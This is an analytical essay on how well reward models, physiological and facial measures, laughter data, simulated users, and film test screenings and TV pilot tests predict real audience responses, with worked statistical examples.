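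A reward model that is given only the text produces the same score with or without a byline. If its raters didn't know who wrote each piece, but the audience will see an "AI-generated" notice, the model will probably overestimate how well AI work does against human work. Its ranking may well hold when a developer is picking the best of twenty AI jokes, because they all carry the same notice. With an LLM judge, it makes sense to remove any mention of the author before scoring.

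### What a proper test of transfer would need

*Beyond Correctness* used separate panels to study what its subtitle calls "subjective writing preferences across cultures". Four annotators graded the English texts and seven others graded the Chinese ones. Bilingual experts checked on a sample that the two panels applied the same standards. The benchmark can therefore measure whether a model matches each panel, but not whether a model that has learned one culture's taste works for the other, because the tested models learned from neither panel and the panels graded different texts.

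A proper test would train a model on one group's judgements of one kind of work and then change one thing at a time. Researchers would measure the model's accuracy on new works of the same kind judged by the same group, on a different kind of work judged by the same group, and on the original kind of work judged by a second group. They would then change both the group and the kind of work together.

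They would also need to know how often the two groups agree. Suppose a model predicts the first group's majority choice on 80% of pairs, and the two groups' majorities agree on 70%. The model matches the second group when it is right about the first and the groups agree, or when it is wrong about the first and they disagree. If its mistakes have nothing to do with the disagreements, its expected accuracy for the second group is

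0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62.

A fall from 80% to 62% would then mean only that the groups have different tastes, and the remedy would be to collect judgements from the second group. A fall to 52% would suggest that the model had relied on something that did not matter to the second group, such as the conventions of one forum. In practice, the model's mistakes and the groups' disagreements probably fall on the same close pairs, so the expected figure would be somewhat higher than 62%.

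None of the studies above makes all these comparisons. Fein et al. trained their model on Reddit votes and tested it on crowd workers' judgements, but the stories changed along with the readers. Ismayilzada et al. and Chakrabarty et al. had two groups judge the same texts, which is the hardest part to arrange, but they didn't train a reward model on either group's judgements. Chakrabarty et al. collected 10,920 judgements, which is probably enough for a small experiment that trains a model on the general readers' judgements and tests it on those of the MFA graduates.

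None of these humor or image studies trains a model on ratings from one country or age group and tests it on ratings from another. Jokes would probably be a hard case, since LaughLab's votes differed by country even among people who were all reading English. Testing across languages is harder still, because wordplay rarely survives translation and a low score could result from the translation. Comparing British with American readers, or twenty-year-olds with sixty-year-olds, would avoid that problem and require little more than recruiting a second panel.

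## Whether a score for emotional impact tracks what people feel

How people judge a story or film can differ from how it makes them feel. A reward model trained on answers to "Which story is more moving?" therefore predicts feelings only to the extent that the answers match what people felt.

### Ways of measuring a feeling

The easiest way to find out what people feel is to ask them. Psychologists often study being moved under the name *kama muta*, a brief, intense feeling that comes with a sudden sense of closeness or belonging. *Moved by Observing the Love of Others* measured it with fourteen statements that people rated from 0 to 6 after watching a video. Three concern bodily signs, such as moist eyes or goosebumps, and three name the feeling ("I was moved"). The other eight concern what the viewer saw between the people in the video, such as "an incredible bond". A viewer who gave those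 eight the top mark and the rest a zero would average 3.4 out of 6 without reporting any feeling, so even a questionnaire about feeling can partly measure how viewers judge what they saw.

People may also mean different things by "moving". *Uncovering the essence of moving experiences in Japanese culture* presents a 33-item scale for the related Japanese concept of *kando*. Its items on hardship and overcoming it did not correlate highly with any part of a kama muta scale. An athlete's slow recovery from injury might therefore count as moving on the *kando* scale but not on the kama muta scale. Raters asked only which story is "more moving" must decide for themselves which meaning to use.

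A questionnaire at the end also can't show which scene had the effect. Some researchers give viewers a dial to turn as their feelings change, which yields a rating for every second. However, viewers have to monitor themselves while they watch. *Accessible Neurobehavioral Anger-Related Markers for Vulnerability to Post-Traumatic Stress Symptoms* got around this by collecting anger ratings during a second viewing, but by then the viewers knew what was coming.

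Researchers can also measure emotional responses without asking people how they feel. Cameras can record facial expressions, and electrodes can pick up activity in the muscles used for smiling and frowning. Skin conductance rises as people sweat slightly. In *Tears Falling on Goosebumps*, a camera recorded participants' goosebumps during film clips, while the participants reported their own tears. Bodily arousal was higher during goosebumps than at other times, higher still during tears, and highest when the two overlapped. Crying also came with stronger bodily responses than feeling like crying.

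### How well the measures agree

Psychologists disagree about whether these measures should match. On one view, an emotion is a single internal process that drives the feeling, the face and the body together, so each should be a fair guide to the others. On another, "emotion" is a name for a set of loosely related responses that often occur separately. *Coherence of emotional response systems* (Mauss, Zerwas and colleagues, 2024) takes a middle position, that how well the measures match depends on the emotion, the person, the setting and the measures used.

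The table gives some typical correlations within individuals. The anger figure is from the film experiment with the second viewing, and the others are from studies that Mauss and colleagues review.

| What people reported | What researchers recorded | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| How funny jokes and cartoons were | Smiling | 0.71 |
| How calm or excited film clips made them | Skin conductance responses | 0.57 |
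| How pleasant or unpleasant film clips were | Skin conductance responses | 0.22 |
| How calm or excited film clips made them | Heart rate | 0.11 |
| How angry a film made them | Heart rate | 0.12 |

The first row comes from a 1995 experiment by Ruch, in which 61 women in Germany looked at jokes and cartoons. The correlation of 0.71 between funniness ratings and smiling suggests that the ratings are a decent guide to whether someone smiled. Suppose a reward model's scores correlate at 0.6 with a person's funniness ratings, and the model has no information about smiling beyond what the ratings contain. Its scores should then correlate with smiling at 0.6 × 0.71, or 0.43. If the ratings and smiling correlated at only 0.22, the result would be 0.13, and the scores would be nearly useless for predicting smiling.

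Heart rate does much worse, at least from moment to moment. In the anger experiment, viewers' hearts clearly beat faster on average during the angriest part of the film than during the mildest, but the second-by-second correlation was 0.12. So a measure that distinguishes two long scenes can still be a poor guide to individual lines.

Some of the higher correlations in this literature may also be inflated. Bodies react with a delay, so researchers often shift one series of measurements against the other by several seconds and keep the best match. This can produce a sizeable correlation between series that are barely related. In one study that Mauss and colleagues tabulate, feeling and physiology correlated at 0.44 during an amusing film and 0.55 during a neutral one, which should have evoked much less emotion. Cuve, Harper and colleagues (2023), in *Coherence and divergence in autonomic‐subjective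 affective space*, write that earlier experiments offer little evidence of agreement between feelings and signals such as heart rate.

Faces are a better guide to amusement than to most other emotions. In *Coherence between Emotion and Facial Expression*, Reisenzein, Studtmann and Horstmann (2013) found strong agreement between amusement and smiling in several experiments, but weak to moderate agreement between smiling and other positive emotions. Surprised or disgusted people showed the traditional expression in only a minority of cases. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) pooled studies of six basic emotions and put the average link between an emotion and its full predicted expression at 0.13. A reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), argues that their data show a substantial association, up to 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology. Both sides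 could be right about the numbers, because an effect that is large for social psychology may still be too weak to tell what one person feels from their face.

It is especially hard to tell from people's faces that they are moved. In *Emotional State of Being Moved Elicited by Films*, which tested 28 people, the most intensely moving films raised activity in the frowning muscle, and only an amusing film raised activity in the smiling muscle. But *From Being Moved to Being Still* cites an experiment in which people smiled more as they were moved. Differences between the films may explain the conflicting results, since a reunion and a deathbed can both be moving. A reward model trained to maximize smiles would probably score the reunion higher and might give the deathbed a low score.

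People's reported bodily sensations agree much better with their reported feelings. In *Feeling moved by music*, ratings of feeling moved correlated at 0.63 with ratings of chills and 0.56 with ratings of warmth in the chest. But these are all self-reports, and someone who believes that moving music gives people chills may report both.

### A model of faces in the cinema

Disney Research and its academic partners built a model from audience reactions alone, described in *Factorized Variational Autoencoders for Modeling Audience Reactions to Movies* (Deng, Navarathna and colleagues, 2017). They fitted a 400-seat theater with infrared cameras and filmed 3,179 people over more than 150 showings of nine films, including *Inside Out* and *Star Wars: The Force Awakens*. Software located 68 points on each face, and the researchers analyzed the positions of these points every second.

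They trained a separate model for each film on 80% of its viewers. The model learned a short list of numbers for each viewer and another for each moment of the film. To predict a viewer's facial expression at a given moment, it multiplied the two lists entry by entry and converted the result into 68 points on the face. Suppose one entry stands for laughing. A viewer who laughs easily might have a 2 there and one who rarely laughs a 0.1, while a good joke has a 3 and a car chase a 0. The model then predicts a laugh of strength 6 from the first viewer at the joke, 0.3 from the second, and none from either during the chase. They did not train the model specifically to detect laughter, but in *Inside Out* two of the entries resembled smiling and laughing, and both peaked in humorous scenes.

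For the remaining 20% of viewers, the model estimated each person's list from the start of the film and predicted their facial expressions for the rest of it. The error fell quickly and leveled off once the model had data from the first 10% of the film, or roughly ten minutes. With data from only the first 5%, it was more accurate than two simpler methods that had data from the whole film.

The model predicted a new viewer's emotions an hour ahead using data on how hundreds of other viewers had reacted to every scene of the same film. Like Jester's methods for recommending jokes, it could not have predicted reactions to a work that had no audience yet.

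Part of the accuracy may also come from the shape of a person's face rather than from reactions. Deng and colleagues note that the model's numbers encode this fixed shape too. In ten minutes the model could learn that someone has a long chin, which would improve every later prediction even if the person never reacted to anything. Predicting the average face gave about ten times the error, but if that was one face for everybody, each viewer's own resting face would be a fairer baseline. The accuracy may level off simply because the model needs about ten minutes to learn a face's shape, though Deng and colleagues suggest that the leveling-off fits a screenwriters' rule that a film has about ten minutes to draw people in.

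The researchers did not ask viewers what they felt because they regarded self-reports as subjective and laborious, and worried that viewers who stopped to record their feelings would miss parts of the film. Without those reports, the researchers could not check whether a smile reflected what a viewer felt. Their method models movement and, according to Caltech's account of the project, could also model how trees in a forest respond to wind.

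### Chemicals in cinema air

*Cinema audiences reproducibly vary the chemical composition of air during films* (Williams, Stönner and colleagues, 2016) measured the air in the ventilation of a cinema in Mainz, Germany. It tracked carbon dioxide and over a hundred other compounds every 30 seconds during 108 screenings of 16 films, attended by more than 9,500 people. At four screenings of the second *Hunger Games* film, isoprene, a gas in human breath, peaked when the heroine's dress catches fire and again when the final battle begins. The audiences were different each time, so the film must have caused the peaks.

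The link between the peaks and feeling is less clear. Muscles release isoprene when they move, and its level also jumped at the end of each film, when people stood up to leave. The peaks could come from fear or from a few hundred people shifting in their seats.

The researchers next tested whether they could tell from the air what kind of scene was on the screen, using labels such as "comedy" and "injury" that ten volunteers had given the films. They measured success by the AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random moment with the label than to a random moment without it. Like pairwise accuracy, it is 0.5 for guessing. The AUC was 0.85 for injury, 0.78 for comedy and 0.75 for suspense, but only 0.55 for chases. No compound had a significant link to romance, so the method was least useful for tender scenes, which a score for emotional impact would most need to recognize.

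These figures may also overstate how well the method works. Williams and colleagues tested on a randomly chosen third of the data, so other screenings of the same film could be in the training set, and a model could do well by recognizing the film. In *Proof of concept study*, a follow-up with 135 screenings and over 13,000 people, Stönner, Edtbauer and colleagues (2018) held out whole films and predicted each film's age rating. Most of the 66 compounds did about as well as guessing. Isoprene did better, with AUCs of 0.84, 0.74 and 0.70 for films rated suitable from ages 0, 6 and 12. Models trained on shuffled ratings did at least as well about 1%, 5% and 16% of the time. With 66 compounds tested, a 1% result for one of them would not be surprising by chance, and the researchers did not correct for this.

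Both studies recorded the bodily reactions of cinema audiences, but neither collected viewers' own reports of how they felt. The labels came from volunteers and a ratings board, so the models linked the audience's breath to other people's judgements of the films.

### Laughter in recorded comedy

Laughter is easier to interpret than gases or face points, because people roughly agree on what it means, and it is also easy to collect. *Predicting Audience's Laughter Using Convolutional Neural Network* (2017) used 1,192 transcripts of TED talks in which "(Laughter)" marks where the audience laughed. It paired each of 4,726 sentences that got a laugh with one that didn't, at most seven sentences away in the same talk. A model therefore couldn't succeed just by learning which speakers or subjects are funny.

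*So You Think You're Funny?* (2021) scored clips of stand-up comedy by audience laughter and compared the scores with three annotators' judgements. The two agreed substantially, which fits the strong link between funniness ratings and smiling. But if the annotators could hear the laughter, it may have influenced them. *From Punchlines to Predictions* (2025) cites an argument that canned laughter makes weak jokes seem funnier, and a real crowd's laughter could do the same.

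*Timing In stand-up Comedy* (Zribi, Cafiero and colleagues, 2026) found that recent laughter predicted new laughs better than the text did. The study analyzed 90 Netflix specials with software that detects laughter. At each second when the audience was not already laughing, a model predicted whether a new laugh would begin within two seconds, which happened 17% of the time. On 14 shows kept out of training, a model that used only the laughter of the past ten seconds had an AUC of 0.643, compared with 0.554 for a model that used only the text. A model that used all the information, including the comedian's movements and the camera shots, scored 0.647.

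The words may matter more than this result suggests, because the model's text input was a summary of the whole surrounding minute. That summary could indicate that the comedian was talking about food, but not that a punchline had just arrived. Recent laughter may also predict more laughter because some comedians are funnier or tell jokes closer together. In the same study, comedians moved less on topics that got more laughs, with a correlation of −0.75 over 24 topics. But one "topic" was a mixture of subtitle codes and stage entrances, with a lot of movement and very little laughter, and it may account for much of the correlation.

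Zribi and colleagues' data come from real people laughing, which makes them better evidence than the predicted laughter that Larson used as a reward. But the specials are edited, and most of the audience had presumably bought tickets to see that comedian.

### Readers' empathy and simulated users

Readers' laughter and tears are rarely recorded, so research on text relies on asking people what they felt. *HEART-felt Narratives* (2024) studied empathy with personal stories in a crowdsourced experiment with more than 2,000 people. The researchers used GPT-4 to annotate features of each story's style and found that readers' empathy was associated with vivid emotions, character development and the amount of plot. It was also associated with facts about the reader, which included how empathetic they generally were and whether they had been through something similar to the narrator.

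Here readers reported their own feelings, and their reports varied greatly even for the same story, which a single score per story can't reflect. The language model only described the stories. It was reasonably accurate for most features but had some trouble with expressions of thought and evaluation.

*RLVER* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a medium-sized language model to be an empathetic conversation partner. Its "verifiable emotion rewards" came from a simulated user instead of real people. The simulated user is a program that plays a person in conversation and scores that person's emotional state. After training, the model matched much larger commercial models on the Sentient Benchmark and kept its general reasoning ability. The developers list the saving on human annotation among the method's advantages.

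The reward was not based on anyone's actual feelings. The paper describes the simulator as self-consistent, which is a claim about reliability. A simulator that gave every reply a score of 80 would also be perfectly consistent, so consistency doesn't show that the scores track what people feel. To test this, researchers would have to have people hold the same kinds of conversation, ask them how they felt after each reply, and compare their answers with the simulator's scores. They would need to repeat the test after training, because the trained model may have found replies that score well on the simulator but have little emotional effect on people.

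### Whether to reward the reaction

The case for training on reactions is that they are closer than preference ratings to what a comedian or novelist is trying to cause. A bored rater can choose between two stories without reading them, but can't sweat or get goosebumps on demand. Reactions also happen at a specific moment, so a developer could learn which line made people laugh, whereas a preference pair only shows which whole story the rater preferred.

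People can disguise their reactions, though. Mauss and colleagues' review includes two experiments by Dan-Glauser and Gross in which women looked at emotional pictures and were sometimes told to suppress their reactions. When they did, their feelings, facial expressions and bodily responses matched less closely. People presumably do much the same when they hold back tears in a crowded cinema.

Data on people's reactions also tends to cover few people or few works. The nine studies at the core of that review averaged 101 participants, because such experiments take a lot of work. Deng and colleagues had some 16 million records of faces, but these came from only nine films. That is enough to learn how viewers differ, but too few films to learn much about what makes a film moving. By contrast, Fein and colleagues had more than 43,000 pairs of stories. For now, reactions are probably more useful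 for checking a reward model than for training one. A developer could give a few hundred readers the stories that a model scores highest and lowest for emotional impact, and see whether the readers' feelings differ.

Bodily arousal is particularly risky to reward because it doesn't identify the emotion. Skin conductance tracks how stirred up people are much better than whether they are enjoying themselves, and in the Mainz cinema, injury was the label easiest to detect from the air. A story generator trained to raise arousal might well learn to use gore before grief.

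People in an audience can also affect one another's reactions. *The Mere Co-Presence* found that people who watched a film together had more similar bodily responses than people who watched it in different groups, even though they weren't interacting. A reward based on a crowd's reactions would therefore partly reflect this influence. That is fine for a stand-up routine, which people will mostly hear in a crowd, but misleading for a short story that they will read alone.

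Even a perfect measure of being moved might be a bad thing to maximize. *Psychometric evaluation of the Geneva Sentimentality Scale in Chinese college students* describes being moved as a "powerful persuasive force" in moral and political matters. The videos in *Moved by Observing the Love of Others* got viewers to see members of other groups as more human, but a propagandist could use the same force to do harm. In fiction, a writer rewarded for tears could rely on easy devices such as the death of a dog. Readers may cry and still feel cheated because the story did not deserve that response. A developer could look for such cases by recording readers' reactions at the time and asking them to rate the story the next day. Stories that drew tears but got low ratings would be bad examples to train on.

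## How well test screenings and pilot tests forecast audiences

Film studios and television networks tested unreleased work on small groups of strangers decades before anyone trained a reward model. These tests avoid some weaknesses of preference data because people watch something close to the finished work, usually all of it, and researchers question them soon afterwards. If a few hundred viewers can forecast how millions will respond, a reward model that learned to predict those viewers' judgements might do so too, but predicting them more accurately won't help if the judgements themselves are poor forecasts.

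### A film test screening

Hoyt's *How Audience Testing Works* describes the procedure with help from an anonymous assistant editor at a major studio. An outside firm recruits people at cinemas and shopping malls, mostly aged 18 to 34 because most moviegoers are. The editors add temporary music and effects to a rough cut, and a moderator asks the audience to overlook its flaws. The filmmakers attend the screening and record the audience so they can check later which jokes got a laugh.

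A typical test-screening audience is 300 to 400 people, according to *Recalling War Stories From Test Screenings* (Marich, 2022), a review of a book by Kevin Goetz, who runs the testing firm Screen Engine/ASI. The recruits often don't know which film they will see. One audience in Minneapolis came for *Great Expectations* and was shown *Titanic*. Secrecy may make the reactions more honest, but it also removes the decision to see the film, which people ordinarily base on its title, stars and trailer and which matters a great deal at the box office.

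After the credits, everyone fills in a questionnaire, which the industry calls a card. It asks about the pace, the clarity of the plot, and the best and worst moments. The two figures that get the most attention are the "top two boxes", which is the share of viewers who rate the film "excellent" or "very good", and the share who would "definitely recommend" it to a friend. Hoyt's assistant editor explains that weaker answers add nothing to the recommendation score, so a film that 90 out of 100 people would definitely recommend scores 90. Hoyt gives 80 as the usual sign that a film is ready for release.

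A score like this counts only the viewers who would definitely recommend a film, so it ignores how everyone else felt. Suppose 60% of one film's audience would definitely recommend it and the other 40% probably would, while 65% of another film's audience definitely would and 35% hated it. The second film scores higher, by 65 to 60. The score also varies by chance. With 350 viewers and a score of 80, the margin of error is about four points either way, even if people in the room don't influence each other, and in practice they do. The assistant editor had a friend at the test of *Mission: Impossible II* who reported that Tom Cruise ran to the front and gave people high fives, after which the film scored "through the roof".

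A smaller group then stays to discuss the film with a moderator. The filmmakers recut it, sometimes shoot new scenes, and may test it again. Goetz said in Next TV's *Inside TV's Secret Lab* that a film can have three to five screenings over two months, whereas a television pilot usually gets one chance.

### Buttons, dials and spare cable channels

A pilot is a trial episode that a network uses to decide whether to order a series. The methods for testing pilots came from radio. Time's *Radio* reported that Frank Stanton, the research director of CBS, and Paul Lazarsfeld of Columbia University began building a machine in 1937 to record listeners' reactions. Each listener held a pair of push buttons and pressed when they liked the program. By 1966, according to a later article in Time, CBS's test viewers had a green button for what they liked and a red one for what they didn't. A rival firm,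 Audience Surveys, gave viewers a dial that ran from "very dull" to "very good", and was about to attach electrodes to their fingers.

The television producer Herbert Brodkin asked how anyone could enjoy a Broadway show while constantly thinking about a button or a dial, but networks kept using the dials. Revenge of the Masked Scheduler (2016), a blog by a former scheduling executive at NBC and Fox, describes how Fox's researchers watch the pilot with four moving lines laid over it, one each for younger men, older men, younger women and older women. They hope the lines will stay close together and climb, as they did for the comedy *New Girl*. Viewers can also signal when they would have stopped watching.

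To approximate normal viewing, networks also tested pilots in people's homes. In the late 1980s, NBC typically recruited 400 households by telephone, showed them a pilot on an unused cable channel and phoned them afterwards, TV Guide reports. Viewers didn't have to turn a dial, but researchers couldn't tell who was distracted, for example by cooking dinner. By 2005, spare channels had become scarce, and CBS's research head said a cable test cost three to four times as much as a test in Las Vegas, according to TelevisionWeek's *It’s Time to Put Pilots to the Test* (2005). Each network then wanted at least 400 viewers for each of roughly 20 pilots, all within about two weeks.

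CBS had moved most of its testing to the MGM Grand hotel in Las Vegas, where tourists come from all over the country. When Next TV visited in 2015, about two dozen people at a time sat at computers with dials and tune-out buttons, and CBS aimed for 225 viewers at each stage of a pilot's testing. That is enough for a rough overall score but gives imprecise scores for separate groups. Even with 400 viewers divided into four equal groups, each group would have a margin of error of about ten points.

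On the questionnaire, viewers rate the pilot from excellent to poor, say how much effort they would make to see another episode, and judge each character. Researchers compare the answers with norms, the average scores of earlier pilots. A norm supplies the reference point that a reward model trained on pairs lacks, but it has to come from comparable shows and characters. In *WB Returning to Testing Pad* (Lisotta, 2005), network executives say that dramas generally test better than comedies, and that they compare villains with other villains because viewers mark villains down for being villains.

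Unsolicited responses to a pilot may be the most persuasive. When NBC tested the hospital drama *ER* on cable, people who weren't in the test came across it while changing channels. Cable operators told the network they were getting a large number of calls asking when the second episode would run. These callers had found the show on their own and made an effort to see more of it, which is much closer to what an audience does than ticking "excellent" on a questionnaire.

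### What the testers' own figures are worth

Studios and networks own their test results and seldom publish them, so most claims about accuracy come from people who sell the tests or work with them. Audience Surveys told Time in 1966 that its system was 92% accurate, meaning that it weeded out all but 8% of the shows that would prove unpopular. That figure means little without the number of popular shows the test also rejected, because a test that rejected every show would weed out all the unpopular ones. It's also unclear how the firm could know that a show no network broadcast would have been unpopular.

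The researcher Horace Schwerin told Broadcasting (1949) that programs got very similar scores from home and studio audiences. That is evidence of reliability, but it does not show that the scores predicted popularity, because two groups can agree closely about a program that a much larger group will ignore.

In *Uses and Misuses of Program Research*, Brooks (1991), who headed research at the cable channel USA Network, describes an internal study at one network. Pilots with strong test results were more than twice as likely to succeed as pilots with moderate results, which succeeded more often than those with weak results. Brooks also puts the success rate of new television programs at around 25% in most seasons.

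Suppose that a network airs equal numbers of strong, moderate and weak pilots, that a quarter of them succeed overall, and that the strong ones succeed exactly twice as often as the moderate ones. The strong pilots then succeed roughly 38% to 50% of the time, depending on how badly the weak ones do. Test results that good are well worth using, but at least half of the network's best-testing shows would still fail. Brooks doesn't name the network or say how many pilots the study covered, so this estimate only illustrates what "twice as likely" could mean.

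People who worked with the tests describe a similar pattern. According to Revenge of the Masked Scheduler, pilots that test well often fail, but a pilot that viewers reject "will never succeed". Alan Wurtzel, then NBC's head of research, told Next TV much the same, adding that a pilot can't show how good the second and third episodes will be. Salem (2011), who had worked as an executive at several networks, writes in *The Sked* that each network has its own formula for turning test results into a ratings forecast, and that their records vary and the overall results are mixed.

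The WB network stopped using pilot tests for scheduling in 2004, after its co-chief executive Jordan Levin lost patience with shows that tested well and flopped. It resumed the next year under new management. One season under one set of managers is too little evidence to judge whether the tests made any difference.

### Two films and a model of word of mouth

Academic researchers have published at least one forecasting method that outsiders can examine. *MOVIEMOD* (Eliashberg, Jonker and Sawhney, 2000) set out to predict a film's earnings from a three-hour session with a sample of moviegoers, called a consumer clinic. The method required at least a rough cut of the film but no ticket sales.

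MOVIEMOD treats the public as people moving between six states. Everyone starts as undecided. After hearing about the film, a person becomes either a considerer, who might see it, or a rejecter. A considerer who sees it becomes a positive or negative spreader, who tells others about it and eventually stops and becomes inactive. The model is a Markov chain, in which a person's chance of moving to another state depends on their current state. Eliashberg and colleagues call it "interactive" because that chance also depends on what other people are doing. Undecided people start considering the film faster when there are more positive spreaders.

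The clinic supplies the numbers. People answer questions about how often they go to the cinema and how much they talk about films. They look at the advertising, watch the film, and report what they thought and whether they would discuss it. One question, for example, asks how many weeks they usually go on talking about a film. In the researchers' worked illustration, 30% of people say a week or less, 30% say two to three weeks, 25% four to five and 15% six or more. Counting these answers as 0.5, 2.5, 4.5 and 7 weeks gives an average of

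0.30 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 2.5 + 0.25 × 4.5 + 0.15 × 7 = 3.1 weeks.

To scale up from the sample to the country, the researchers asked people which of about 30 recent films they had seen, and fitted a line relating the share who had seen each film to its national attendance or box office. The line accounted for 94% of the variation between films in the United States and 77% in the Netherlands, so the samples' past moviegoing resembled that of their countries quite well. The questions about word of mouth were much weaker measures. In the Dutch study, questions meant to measure the same habit correlated at only 0.27 on average.

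Knowledge at Wharton, the magazine of Eliashberg's business school, reported that MOVIEMOD used a sample of 140 people to forecast that *Groundhog Day* would earn $69.4 million in the United States. It earned $70.8 million, so the forecast was 2% too low. For the thriller *Shadow Conspiracy* in the Netherlands, MOVIEMOD forecast 19,352 admissions, 4% more than the actual 18,612. Dutch distributors commonly relied on American box-office figures, which would have produced a forecast about 60% too low.

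These are impressive results, but two films are too few to establish how accurate the method usually is. Some of the accuracy must also be luck, because the method can't regularly do as well as it did on *Groundhog Day* with a sample of 140 people, however good the model is. If half of them say they would see a film, the margin of error is about eight percentage points. A forecast proportional to that share could easily be 15% too high or too low from sampling error alone.

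The Dutch study also shows how much audience size depends on things outside the film. Under the distributor's original advertising plan, MOVIEMOD forecast only 13,170 admissions. Disappointed, the distributor tried other plans in the model and adopted one with a forecast 47% higher. Any score for the film alone would have been the same under both plans. Eliashberg and colleagues credit the new plan with an increase of almost 50%, but they are comparing it with the model's forecast for the old plan, which the distributor never carried out. The old plan might have sold 18,000 tickets too.

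### Seinfeld and other stories

*Seinfeld* is a well-known example of a show that tested poorly and later drew a large audience. NBC's research memo on the 1989 pilot rated its performance "WEAK", as Den of Geek's *Seinfeld* recounts. Test viewers complained that little happened, and one told the researchers that "You can't get too excited about going to the Laundromat." Nine years later, over 76 million people watched the final episode.

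TV Guide, which obtained the memo, quotes it as saying "No segment of the audience was eager to watch the show again." Den of Geek gives the line as "No viewer was eager", which is a much stronger claim. A segment is a group such as men under 35, and every group can be unenthusiastic on average even if some people in each love the show. A comedy with an unusual tone may need those people at first.

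Wurtzel calls the story an "urban myth" because, he argues, the pilot NBC tested had almost no relation to the series that followed. The memo shows that the poor test did happen, but he has a point about the series, since the pilot didn't include the character Elaine. The viewers may have been right about the episode they saw. If so, the mistake was to treat their verdict as a forecast for a show the writers had yet to work out.

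Brooks makes a similar argument about other famous cases. The police drama *Hill Street Blues* did badly when test viewers said whether they would watch it. But they liked some of the characters very much, and its makers changed the show before the premiere to address the complaints. The producer Merv Griffin liked to tell interviewers that *Wheel of Fortune* had tested poorly. But Brooks writes that Griffin's company tested two game shows and aired a program that combined the strongest parts of both. Brooks worked in research and had reason to defend it, but the explanation is plausible, because a test can look like a bad forecast when the makers use its results to improve the show.

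Pilots that test well and then fail as series get less publicity, though the testers describe them as more common. Revenge of the Masked Scheduler gives several reasons. A network spends far more on a pilot than on a normal episode, and often changes the director afterwards. Science fiction pilots test above the average for dramas because viewers like the idea, but the characters often get only middling scores, which matters because viewers of a series have to spend years with them. Some comedy pilots are about bringing the characters together and end with someone calling "wait" as the star walks out of the door, so viewers feel good but have no idea what the second episode would be about.

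A pilot test can measure enthusiasm correctly and still not account for competing shows. When the Learning Channel tested *Junkyard Wars*, viewers evidently liked it, but it premiered against CBS's *Big Brother*, which beat it. In Next TV's *TVs test pilots*, Steve McGowan of the channel's parent company says that the test audience could have loved the show, "but compared to what?" People may also say they like what they feel they ought to like. An NBC executive told Lisotta that very high scores sometimes go to programs people think they should watch but don't. The same executive said that hits tend to score in the middle to upper-middle range.

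Some films have succeeded after good test screenings led to a bigger release. *Paranormal Activity*, a horror film made for very little money, was heading straight to video until an audience in Glendale, California, responded so well that the studio put it in cinemas. *Driving Miss Daisy* got a bigger release after a surprisingly good test and later won the Oscar for best picture. Both stories come from a book by Goetz, who makes a living from such tests, but the films' later success is not in doubt. It is harder to treat the tests as forecasts, because they changed how the films were released and so helped to bring about the success they seemed to predict.

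The same goes for films that their makers changed after testing. Test audiences for *Fatal Attraction* wanted the mistress punished, so Paramount replaced her suicide with an ending in which the wife shoots her. Test viewers found the ending of the comedy *Big Daddy* too sweet, so the filmmakers added a party at Hooters. In the Los Angeles Times article *Audience tests*, Sid Ganis, who worked on marketing the first film and produced the second, pointed out that both were big hits. But the original versions might also have been hits if they had been released. Filmmakers who ignored their test audiences have had mixed results. *Seven* did very well, but the second *Charlie's Angels* film lost money in the United States, according to Hoyt.

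Some people in Hollywood have also doubted whether the scores were honest. Joe Farrell and Catherine Paura founded National Research Group, which for years tested films for all the major studios. The Los Angeles Times reports that some people claimed the pair manipulated the data and filtered out bad news, while others saw a conflict of interest in one company serving every studio. Ganis recalled that the studios knew they might be getting "a bit of a sell job" and adjusted the findings to account for it. At Fox, some executives were sure that *Them*, a pilot about aliens living among humans, would be a hit. When it got one of the lowest drama scores ever, they accused their own research department of fixing the results. The researchers had video of the focus groups to show them. Outsiders can't check these accusations, which aren't proof but are a good reason not to take unpublished scores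 on trust.

### Why the stories can't give a hit rate

Counting famous cases can't show how accurate test screenings and pilot tests are, because people remember surprises. Suppose networks aired 1,000 pilots that had tested badly and 995 of them failed. The tests would have been right 99.5% of the time, but there would still be five famous stories about hits that had tested badly.

A list of every show that aired would be better but also misleading, because the test helped decide which shows aired. Suppose we knew how many people would have watched each of six pilots.

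| Pilot | Test score | Audience if aired (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 4 |
| B | 50 | 8 |
| C | 60 | 6 |
| D | 70 | 10 |
| E | 80 | 14 |
| F | 90 | 12 |

Across all six shows, the correlation between test score and audience size is 0.89, so the test is excellent. If the network airs only D, E and F, which had the best scores, the correlation falls to 0.50. If it airs only E and F, the show with the better test score gets the smaller audience, and a critic can say that the tests have it backwards. The test was most valuable for keeping A, B and C off the air, but the ratings don't reflect this because those shows never aired.

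Repairing a pilot after testing can lower the correlation further. Suppose viewers of pilot A hated one scene, the producers cut it, and the network airs A alongside D, E and F. If A now attracts 12 million people, the correlation among the four aired shows falls to 0.19, because the records still list A with a score of 40. Roughly this happened with the comedy *Mad About You*. In the original pilot, the newlyweds had sex on the kitchen counter while their family was in the next room. The test audience disliked that but liked the couple and the idea of the show. According to "Revenge of the Masked Scheduler", the counter was the problem and removing it solved it. The series ran for seven seasons, so it would count against the test in a table of scores and outcomes.

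For a large number of pilots there is a standard formula. Let r be the correlation across all pilots and u the spread of test scores among the aired ones, divided by the spread among all of them. If the network chooses by test score alone, the correlation among aired pilots is

r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²).

If scores follow a bell curve and the network airs only the top-scoring third, u (the standard deviation of scores among aired shows divided by that among all tested shows) is about 0.53. A correlation of 0.60 among all tested shows would then fall to 0.37 among aired shows. Networks also consider schedules, stars and budgets, so test scores among aired shows vary more than this and the correlation would fall less.

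Distortions can also make the tests look more accurate than they are. A network may give a pilot that tested well a better time slot and more advertising, and the extra viewers then count as evidence that the test was right. Without knowing how often this happens, we can't say whether the true correlation is higher or lower than the one we observe.

The claim that pilots never succeed if they test badly has the same weakness. Fox left *Them* off its schedule, so we can't know whether it would have found an audience. Some such pilots do air, because networks have slots to fill or executives overrule the research, and testers presumably base their confidence on these. But a network may do less to promote a show it was reluctant to air, which could contribute to the show's failure.

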